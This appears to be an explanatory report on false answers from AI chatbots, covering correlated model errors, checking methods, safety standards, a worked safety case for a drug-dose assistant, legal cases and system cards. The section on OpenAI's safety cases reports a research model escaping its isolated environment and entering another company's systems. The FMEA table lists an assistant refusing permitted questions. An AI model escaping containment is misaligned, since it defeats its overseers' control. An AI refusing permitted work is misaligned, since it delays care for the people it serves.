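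Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, since text with shared patterns compresses better together than apart. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they found that pairs whose responses had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Adding differences in the responses' meaning to this measure did not improve the prediction.

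They then used the measure to pick diverse groups of five models and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. The gain is small but adds nothing to the cost of each question. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups declined to answer more often but were no more accurate than the others at the same coverage.

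Voting can also be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though weak models in the group would also lower its accuracy. Shared errors must account for much of the gap, because 15 independent models that were each right only 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user can't know which one to believe.

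Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for people. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%. If the correlation were 0.2, averaging would reduce it by about 32%. Some of the models' correlation may be unavoidable, since forecasters with the same evidence will all be surprised by the same unlikely events.

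### Voting over repeated samples

The easiest method to build is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This can help because models are inconsistent. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that both ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025 gave different answers when researchers repeated a question.

Voting across several samples makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. The table assumes five independent samples and only one plausible wrong answer.

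| Wrong in a single sample | Wrong after a vote of five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the model had a 10% error rate on half of the questions and a 70% error rate on the other half, voting would raise the overall error rate from 40% to 42% and take five times the computation. The errors that survived a vote in the five-nines study were also concentrated on a few inputs. It is often better to use the extra samples to detect disagreement and decline to answer when it occurs, as in the two-answer check on SimpleQA.

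### Critics and claim checkers

A critic is a second model that reads an answer and looks for mistakes. It tends to approve errors it would have made itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used each model as a judge, grading the other models against its own answers, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated better models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. A weak critic can therefore make a strong model worse. These judges only compared answers with their own, so a critic that looks for evidence may do better.

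*The Hallucination Snowball* found that when several models work in sequence, a critic between stages stops more false facts than one at the end. However, each extra check requires another model call.

A claim checker compares an answer with a source document instead of relying on its own memory. The Dutch company AFAS used chatbots to draft replies to customers, and an employee had to check each one before sending it. The University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (2026) describes a checker that researchers built to speed up these checks. They modelled it on how the company's experts assess answers.

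False alarms are the main difficulty with checkers. If 50 of 1,000 answers were ungrounded, a checker with the error rates GPT-5 had as a judge in Google's FACTS suite would stop 34 of them but also reject 260 of the 950 grounded answers. A smaller model costs less to run but may miss more ungrounded answers. The more thorough *DeepFact* checker costs about $35 for a long answer.

### Looking facts up with ordinary software

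A program can check some claims without using a model. It can look up a citation in a library catalogue, compare a dose with the limit in a hospital's drug database, or fetch a price from a shop's records. These look-ups take little computing power and don't depend on the language model's training.

Citations are a good place to start because models often get them wrong. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked five chatbots for ten scientific references on health topics. In 25 attempts, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. In the study by Rao and colleagues, a simple link-testing program removed most of the broken links, but such a program can't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

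For a dose, the program has to find the drug, the amount and the patient's weight in the conversation. If the database allows up to 10 mg per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kg, the program blocks any answer above 200 mg. It would not catch a dose that is too low unless the database also has a minimum, and it fails if it reads the wrong number or the database is out of date. For prices, a developer can avoid the risk of reading the wrong number by having the software insert the figure, so that the model never writes it.

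### People as a safeguard

A human reviewer also has a miss rate. Even the specialists in the *DeepFact* study mislabelled 39% of the hidden test claims.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt system that gave correct information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the information made people more sceptical.

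Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied it in five experiments with 3,132 people, according to the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026). Participants answered difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who received AI advice that was often wrong gave a third as many right answers but were more than twice as confident. Because the advice was so often wrong, this result doesn't show the effect of AI advice in general. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, more than half of the participants chose to use ChatGPT when it was optional, and Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that users tended to accept its wrong answers.

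Giving people a way to check a chatbot's answers is not enough. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some users always checked the answers and others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Automation bias also makes reviewers miss more false answers when an earlier check has approved them. Suppose an automatic checker stops 60 of 100 false answers, and a reviewer working alone misses 40% of the false answers they see. If the two fail independently, 16 false answers reach users. But if the reviewer sees that the checker approved the remaining 40 and misses 80% of them as a result, 32 reach users. An operator can measure this effect by adding known false answers to the reviewer's queue and marking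 only some of them as approved by the checker.

### Choosing checks that fail differently

Two checks add little to each other if they use the same model, the same evidence or the same verdict.

| Combination | What the checks share | What the second one can add |
|---|---|---|
| Several samples from one model | Weights, prompt and documents | Catches random slips |
| Models from two companies | Probably much of their training text, and many wrong answers | Catches some errors of memory |
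| A model and a claim checker with the same document | The document | Catches misreadings and invented details |
| A model and a look-up in a separately maintained database | Little, unless both took an error from the same source | Catches wrong citations, doses or prices |
| A checker and a reviewer who sees its verdict first | The verdict | May add very little |
| A checker and a reviewer who reads the source first | The source | Catches errors of interpretation |

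If a model has learned that Saturn has 82 moons, five samples will probably all give 82, and a second model trained on the same old articles may give the same number. A claim checker that relies on NASA's older page would reject 82 but approve 274. Comparing the answer with the Minor Planet Center's current count would catch both wrong numbers.

Developers can measure how much two checks overlap by running both on the same set of known false answers. Suppose each check misses 20 out of 200. If the checks were independent, they would miss about two of the same answers. If they miss ten of the same answers, β is about 50%, and the money for a third check of the same kind would be better spent on a different kind of evidence.

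## Safety standards and safety cases

A hospital that combines a model, a claim checker and a pharmacist still has to decide whether the combination is safe enough to use. Aircraft makers and chemical companies face the same decision about computers whose target failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Their engineers start with hazard analysis, listing the ways a system could hurt someone and estimating how severe and how likely each one is. They use this analysis to derive safety requirements, and trace each one to the part of the design that meets it and the tests that check it. Development has to be more rigorous when the possible harm is worse. Assessors who did not build the system examine the results, and engineers analyse the effects of every later change before they make it.

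### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and industries such as rail and process control have their own versions. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would become dangerous once in ten years, and the company will accept a rupture no more than once in 5,000 years. A system that shuts the reactor down can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a requirement that falls in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

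Engineers can calculate how much the hardware contributes to this figure, because sensors and valves wear out at rates that operators can record. Software instead fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, and engineers call these failures systematic. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failures. The standard instead gives each component a "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of how suitable the component is for a safety function at a given SIL.

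Developers earn a higher rating by using more of the techniques that the standard lists, such as formal specification and structured testing. The standard also grades the independence of the assessor, from another person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults in a running system, and advises against that use from SIL 2 upwards.

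### DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. A hazard analysis of the whole aircraft determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
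| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

At level A, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If software deploys the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. Developers also trace every requirement to the code and every piece of code to a requirement, and they have to remove or justify any code they can't trace.

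Regulators want a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C doesn't specify a failure rate for level A. Like IEC 61508, it relies on the development process because testing can't demonstrate a rate that low. Careful development clearly removes faults, but engineers have to judge how far it lowers the failure rate, a subject Ladkin calls controversial.

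The process also protects less well against wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software MCAS behaved largely as Boeing had specified. The specification let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing's hazard analysis had underestimated the danger.

### A safety case for a drug-dose assistant

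DO-178C lists the evidence that developers must produce but mostly does not state why that evidence makes an aircraft safe. A safety case sets out this reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

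Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. The model finds the drug in the hospital's formulary, its official list of medicines and doses, and writes an answer. Ordinary software then compares the dose with a maximum from a separate database. The hazard is that a patient receives a harmful overdose because the assistant gave a wrong dose. The hospital expects 100,000 questions a year and will tolerate one serious overdose in ten years, or one per million questions.

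The assistant may answer questions about standard adult doses of 400 drugs. It has to refer questions about children, pregnancy, kidney failure and combinations of drugs to a pharmacist. These questions are harder partly because they depend on more sources. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a 62-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and severe kidney disease who may need an anticoagulant. The system in that example has to consult treatment guidelines, the patient's chart, the hospital's formulary and databases of drug interactions, and these sources may contradict each other.

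This is a fragment of the hospital's argument, with invented numbers.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of answers give a wrong dose | 600 independent questions drawn from real use, with no wrong doses |
| About 10% of wrong doses are high enough to cause serious harm | Pharmacists' review of wrong answers from harder tests |
| The dose limit check misses at most 1% of harmful doses | 300 planted overdoses, all caught |
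| Nurses fail to notice about 10% of the harmful doses that remain | Planted errors in simulated shifts |

Multiplying the four figures (0.005 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1) gives one serious overdose per two million questions. At 100,000 questions a year, that is one in 20 years, half the tolerable rate. Showing that the whole service meets the target of one per million would take about three million trials without a serious overdose. Testing each step separately takes only a few hundred tests per step, but this works only because the hospital assumes that the steps fail independently.

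That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. The dose limit check uses the drug name the model extracted from the question. If a nurse asks about hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the model reads it as hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, the software will check a hydralazine dose against hydralazine's limit and approve it. The 300 planted overdoses would not reveal this problem if the testers always gave the check the right drug name.

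If one in ten harmful errors comes from such a mix-up, the check misses 10.9% of them rather than 1%. The expected rate rises to about one serious overdose every two years, five times the tolerable rate. If nurses also trust answers that have passed the check, and so miss 40% of harmful doses instead of 10%, the hospital can expect about two serious overdoses a year, even though the model's accuracy is the same in all three calculations.

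The fragment also depends on the formulary being right, the assistant recognising the questions it must refer, and nurses being able to reach a pharmacist in time. A complete safety case would need evidence for each of these.

### Failure modes and effects

The safety case above starts from one hazard, whereas failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure to its effect on people. They commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 for detection means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. They then multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

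Three rows for the dose assistant might look like this, again with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misplaces a decimal point and writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Tenfold overdose, unless the limit check stops it | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Model loses an earlier message saying that the patient has kidney failure | Patient gets a standard dose that their kidneys can't clear | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
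| Assistant declines a question it is allowed to answer | Nurse phones the pharmacist, and treatment starts later | 3 | 8 | 1 | 24 |

Ranking these failures by probability of failure on demand would put unnecessary refusals first, because they are the most frequent, while ranking by severity alone would put the decimal point error first. Multiplying probability by severity draws attention to the lost message, which is fairly rare but hard to detect because the dose is within the limit for an ordinary adult. Vinay notes that when old messages drop out of a model's context, the system produces no failure signal and behaves as if the information had never existed.

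One remedy is a form that requires the nurse to enter the patient's kidney function with each question, so that ordinary software can refer the case to a pharmacist. If this lowered the occurrence score from 3 to 1, the product would fall to 72, still the highest of the three.

The scores only rank failures, so multiplying them can mislead. A nearly harmless fault with scores of 2, 10 and 3 would have a product of 60, higher than that of a possible tenfold overdose. For this reason, a 2019 handbook for the car industry replaced the product with a table of priorities that gives the most weight to severity. Engineers in a hospital could likewise require a review of every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

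### Why language models fit these standards badly

A developer can specify completely when a reactor should shut down. For a language model that answers nurses' questions about drugs, the requirement "give the correct dose" is clear enough, but nobody can list every question a nurse may ask or every acceptable way to answer it. Nurses may use abbreviations, misspell drug names, or ask about two patients at once. According to Vinay, models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, and developers may then blame the model's reasoning for an error caused by the ambiguous question.

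Even with a complete list of requirements, an engineer could not trace them to the model's weights. The code coverage tests in DO-178C would also be a poor measure of how thoroughly a model had been tested. A model's software consists mainly of the same matrix multiplications repeated for each token, so a few prompts could execute nearly every line while testing only a few facts. A general-purpose model can also write poems and discuss football. No hospital requirement calls for these abilities, and the hospital can't remove them as it would remove unused code.

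Frequent new versions make the problem worse. Under both standards, developers analyse what a change could affect and repeat the relevant tests. When a supplier retrains a model, every answer may change, so the hospital has to repeat all the tests. Evidence from long use also loses much of its value because it concerns the earlier version. IEC 61508 allows such evidence under the heading "proven in use", and the IEC lists new explanations and examples of it among the changes in the third edition. A hospital that can stay on a fixed version avoids some retesting until the supplier withdraws that version.

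### Treating the model as an unproven component

The main reply to these objections is that the hospital doesn't have to prove the model safe if it treats the model as an unproven component, restricts what it does, and relies on other parts of the system for safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls. It treats AI that carries out a safety function as a separate case.

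For the dose assistant, the hospital could have the model produce only a drug name and a type of question, such as "maximum daily dose". Ordinary software would look up the number and display it with the drug's full name, and the nurse would confirm the name. The model could no longer misplace a decimal point, because it would never write a dose. Engineers could develop and test the look-up software by conventional methods. The most important remaining error would be choosing the wrong drug, and the hospital could measure how often nurses confirm a wrong name.

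A check should count in the argument only if it meets certain conditions. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives three conditions for a layer of protection in an industrial plant: it must not be able to share a common-cause failure with the other layers, its design must address both random and systematic failures, and operators must be able to test it regularly. In the original design, the limit check fails the first condition because it depends on the model's reading of the drug name. Having the nurse select the drug in a box would remove that dependence.

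Zhao adds that the reliability a model needs has to be derived from the requirements of the whole system, including its safeguards and how they depend on each other. In the hospital's calculation, halving the model's error rate has the same effect as halving the share of wrong names that nurses confirm. Redesigning the confirmation screen may be much easier than improving the model.

Restricting the assistant to a fixed list of drugs and types of question makes it far less useful. It becomes little more than a convenient way to search the formulary, and a search box might do nearly as well. The approach also works only if someone can build a check that is simpler and more dependable than the model. That is feasible for a maximum dose but much harder for a free-text explanation of why a patient should change treatment, where the checker may have to be another language model.

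### Standards for machine learning

Several standards bodies have tried to adapt these methods to systems that learn from data. Most of this work concerns vehicles, aircraft and machinery.

| Document | Status | Relevance to a dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less than a full standard | Requirements for datasets, and an argument that connects test results to safety |
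| UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles and other products | Third edition published in 2023 | A safety case, with measurements in use that can show its claims to be false |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation | Second issue published in 2024, followed by a consultation on detailed rules from November 2025 | A defined range of operating conditions, and data that represent it |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting on the first part closed on November 13, 2026 | A rule on which kinds of AI the standard covers |

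None of these documents sets an acceptable rate of false statements, and a hospital product would also have to follow medical-device standards. Some of the documents' methods would still apply. UL 4600, for example, ties measurements made in service to particular claims in the safety case. If the hospital claims that at most 0.5% of answers give a wrong dose, pharmacists could check 1,000 random answers a month. If the claim is true, they should find about five errors or fewer. Finding 12 would be strong evidence that it is false, even if no patient had been harmed.

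EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. A hospital could show this for its test questions but not for a commercial model's pretraining text, which the supplier usually keeps private. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers training data, so a hospital would have the same problem with that standard.

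The main changes in the new edition of IEC 61508 include a clarification of its scope for AI and requirements on the independence of safety assurance (IEC, 2026). The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts software into three technology classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and class III is AI for which engineers can't yet identify adequate methods.

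That draft of the standard covers class I, and class II in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs it. A large language model would probably belong in class III if it carried out the safety function itself. How the standard will treat class III is not entirely settled, because BSI's draft of the part on software also lists it. TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, which contains example applications, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments in April 2026.

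### OpenAI and safety cases

AI developers have started to adopt safety cases for a different set of risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

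OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's combined safeguards: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what they do. According to a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard.

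These procedures address models that escape containment, act against their developers' intentions, or help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risks that 日本時事新聞 describes do not include a chatbot stating a wrong dose, so a hospital could not rely on OpenAI's reviews in place of its own safety case.

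The arguments also differ. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a developer of a current system could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A hospital can't argue that a model is incapable of stating a wrong dose, since a weaker model is, if anything, more likely to state one.

OpenAI's assessors are also less independent than IEC 61508 requires at its highest level. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal advisory group may review decisions at each stage, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outside organisations test the most capable models before public release, but this testing does not assess the whole argument for a model's safety.

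### The danger of confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI assistant that nurses have used for a year without a known accident, particularly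 if nobody checks its answers for unnoticed errors.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who know the system prepare them. Defenders of safety cases point out that engineers can be just as biased when they follow a checklist, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge.

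Eliminative argumentation makes looking for flaws part of building a safety case. Engineers list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and gain confidence as they rule each one out. For example, one defeater for the claim "the limit check catches harmful doses" is that the model may have given the check the wrong drug name. A team that wrote this down would have a reason to test drugs with similar names. The method still depends on engineers thinking of the relevant defeaters.

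Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites several such projects. A model may list possibilities that a tired engineer would miss, but it may also overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. A more independent critic of the dose assistant would be a pharmacist who did not help build it and who has time and permission to look for dangerous answers.

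## Rules, release decisions and monitoring after release

A hospital that has a safety case for its drug-dose assistant must still obey the law, decide when to accept a new version of the model, and watch for errors in use. Existing laws require accuracy only in general terms, and companies set the numerical targets.

### Legal duties on accuracy

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it asks | Maximum error rate |
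|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, stated in the instructions for use | None |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 5 | Any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Accurate personal data, and reasonable steps to correct or erase errors | None |
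| Generative AI profile of the US standards agency NIST | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Measuring and managing "confabulation", its term for confident false statements | None |

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it performs certain tasks, such as screening job applicants, or if it forms part of a product that EU law already regulates. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. The dose assistant would probably belong to the second group if a company sold it as a medical device. The quiz writer's general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

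A stated accuracy level helps buyers only if they know what the number means, and Article 15 doesn't specify which kind of figure a provider should use. The same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 give an error rate of 12% or 57%, depending on the denominator.

The GDPR already applies to chatbots, but only to statements about people. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he was in prison for murdering two of his sons, and mixed this false claim with true details about his family and home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it began searching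 the web, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model.

European data protection authorities have said that warning users about errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, but they have not said how many errors would be acceptable. The principle covers only personal data, so it does not apply to a wrong drug dose that isn't linked to a patient.

### False answers in court

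Courts have dealt with specific false statements and the harm they caused. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using an AI tool, but objected that the lawyers had not checked the cases and had stood by them after the other side could not find them.

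The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about false material generated by AI. The New York Times reported that it held 509 decisions in November 2025, and a year later the number is almost certainly much higher. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers wrote with AI in that time, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation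 took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, but the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to one that did.

The developer of a general chatbot may be better protected. In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, noting that the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, that the journalist had not believed the claim, and that Walters had shown no damage. Such warnings do not, however, satisfy the accuracy principle in European data protection law.

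### What developers publish

To compare models, buyers can read the developers' system cards. The table compares the factuality tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the paper by Cheng and colleagues on Google's FACTS suite.

| Model | Questions | Measure | Sample size and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error | Responses with any error, and responses that repeat the flagged one | Text gives no number of conversations |
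| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The public questions from AA-Omniscience | Correct minus incorrect answers | Text mentions error bars but not their width |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The four FACTS tests | Correct answers | 95% intervals, such as ±2.1 points for grounding |

These results cannot be compared with one another, and none estimates how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. OpenAI published such an estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its later system cards for smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list only the test on flagged conversations.

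Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses. If Anthropic used all 600 public questions, the margin of error is about six points. Artificial Analysis's figures for Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stronger safeguards, give a net score of about 43 on the full benchmark. The fallback to another Claude model or differences in settings could explain part of the gap. Contamination is another possibility, because the public questions came out in November 2025 and the model's training data run to June 2026.

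Companies can also change which tests they publish. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview had sections on false premises and on factual errors in other languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a 12-language test and was unsure about 55.2%. The card for Mythos 5.1 has neither section, so readers can't tell from it whether those figures improved.

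An improvement on one test may not extend to others. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the FACTS search test and 35% lower on the memory test, counting questions the model declined to answer as errors. Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounding test.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 shows why the missing details matter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post:

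| Version of the post | GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| First copies, mid-afternoon | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Copy from 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| The next evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Astra's hallucination rate is about a third of its predecessor's in the first and last versions, and about a fifth in the middle one. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and run, and that its corrections gave the best estimate for the available models. That variation is as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

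Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card has "barely any details" about this test and omits the number of items. With 300 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a true rate of 2% would be plausible. With 3,000 items, the margin would be 0.7 points. The same card gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of resistance to misuse, so OpenAI could presumably have calculated them for this test too.

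Independent tests support the direction of OpenAI's claim. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis and Vals AI saw no major advance in Astra overall, but that its hallucinations had fallen significantly.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that companies should explain what has changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. System cards already come close to this. OpenAI's card has a dated note about correcting Astra's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after publication.

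### Release gates and error budgets

A company that runs a chatbot can measure the chatbot's error rate and use it to decide when to release changes. A release gate is a test that a new version has to pass before users get it. An error budget sets how many failures are allowed over a period. Google's engineers popularised error budgets for websites and other online services, where developers want to release changes quickly but each change may break something.

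Suppose a chatbot gives 200,000 answers a month and the company's target is 99.5% correct. The error budget is the remaining 0.5%, or 1,000 wrong answers. Developers may release changes while the month's total of wrong answers is below 1,000. When it reaches 1,000, they release only repairs until the next month.

If the chatbot normally gets 0.4% of answers wrong, it uses up about 27 of its allowed failures a day and ends the month with 200 left. Suppose the company switches after ten days to a model that gets 0.8% wrong. By then the chatbot has used 267 of its allowed failures, and it now uses about 53 a day, so the budget runs out on day 24. The company would then have a clear reason to go back to the old model.

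All this depends on being able to count wrong answers. A website's servers record most of their own failures, such as pages that don't load, at almost no cost. But a language model's false answer looks like any other answer in the logs, so the company needs another way to find it.

- **A judge model checks every answer.** With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, it flags 900 of 1,000 wrong answers and 5,970 right ones. The company can correct for this, but if the specificity is really 0.965, the corrected total comes out at about 2,100 instead of 1,000.
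- **People check a random sample.** If they find ten wrong answers in 2,000, the month's total could be anywhere from about 480 to 1,840. To get within 100 of the true total, they would have to check about 55,000 answers.
- **Users report errors.** This costs little, but the budget then counts only errors that users notice. A more persuasive model could appear more reliable.

A looser target is much easier to monitor. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate the monthly number of wrong answers to within about 20%. For a 99.5% target, an error budget is practical mainly for claims that ordinary software can check, such as prices and links.

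To decide whether to release a new version, the company can have it and the old version answer the same recent questions, and then check only the answers that differ in substance. Errors that both versions share don't affect the comparison, so people have far fewer answers to read.

Error budgets need two changes to work for facts. First, dangerous errors should have a separate, much smaller budget, because a plain count treats all errors alike. Second, corrections to documents should continue during a freeze on other changes, because stopping them can create errors as facts change. For example, a chatbot whose operator froze its documents in early March 2026 would have begun to give the wrong number of moons for Saturn later that month.

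### Changes between versions

A newer model can be less accurate than the one it replaces. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If the rise was more than chance variation, a company that strictly refused to release less accurate models would have skipped GPT-5.1.

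In OpenAI's original GPT-5 card, the same rate for the thinking model was 4.8%, not 7.3%. The questions, the judge or the version of the model must have changed in between, so only figures from the same card are comparable.

Users' first impressions are weaker evidence, because a few hours of use can reveal a serious fault but can't establish how often it occurs. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology report, described developers complaining within hours of GPT-6.2's release in November 2026 that the model was unstable and hallucinated more, although OpenAI's benchmark results had improved.

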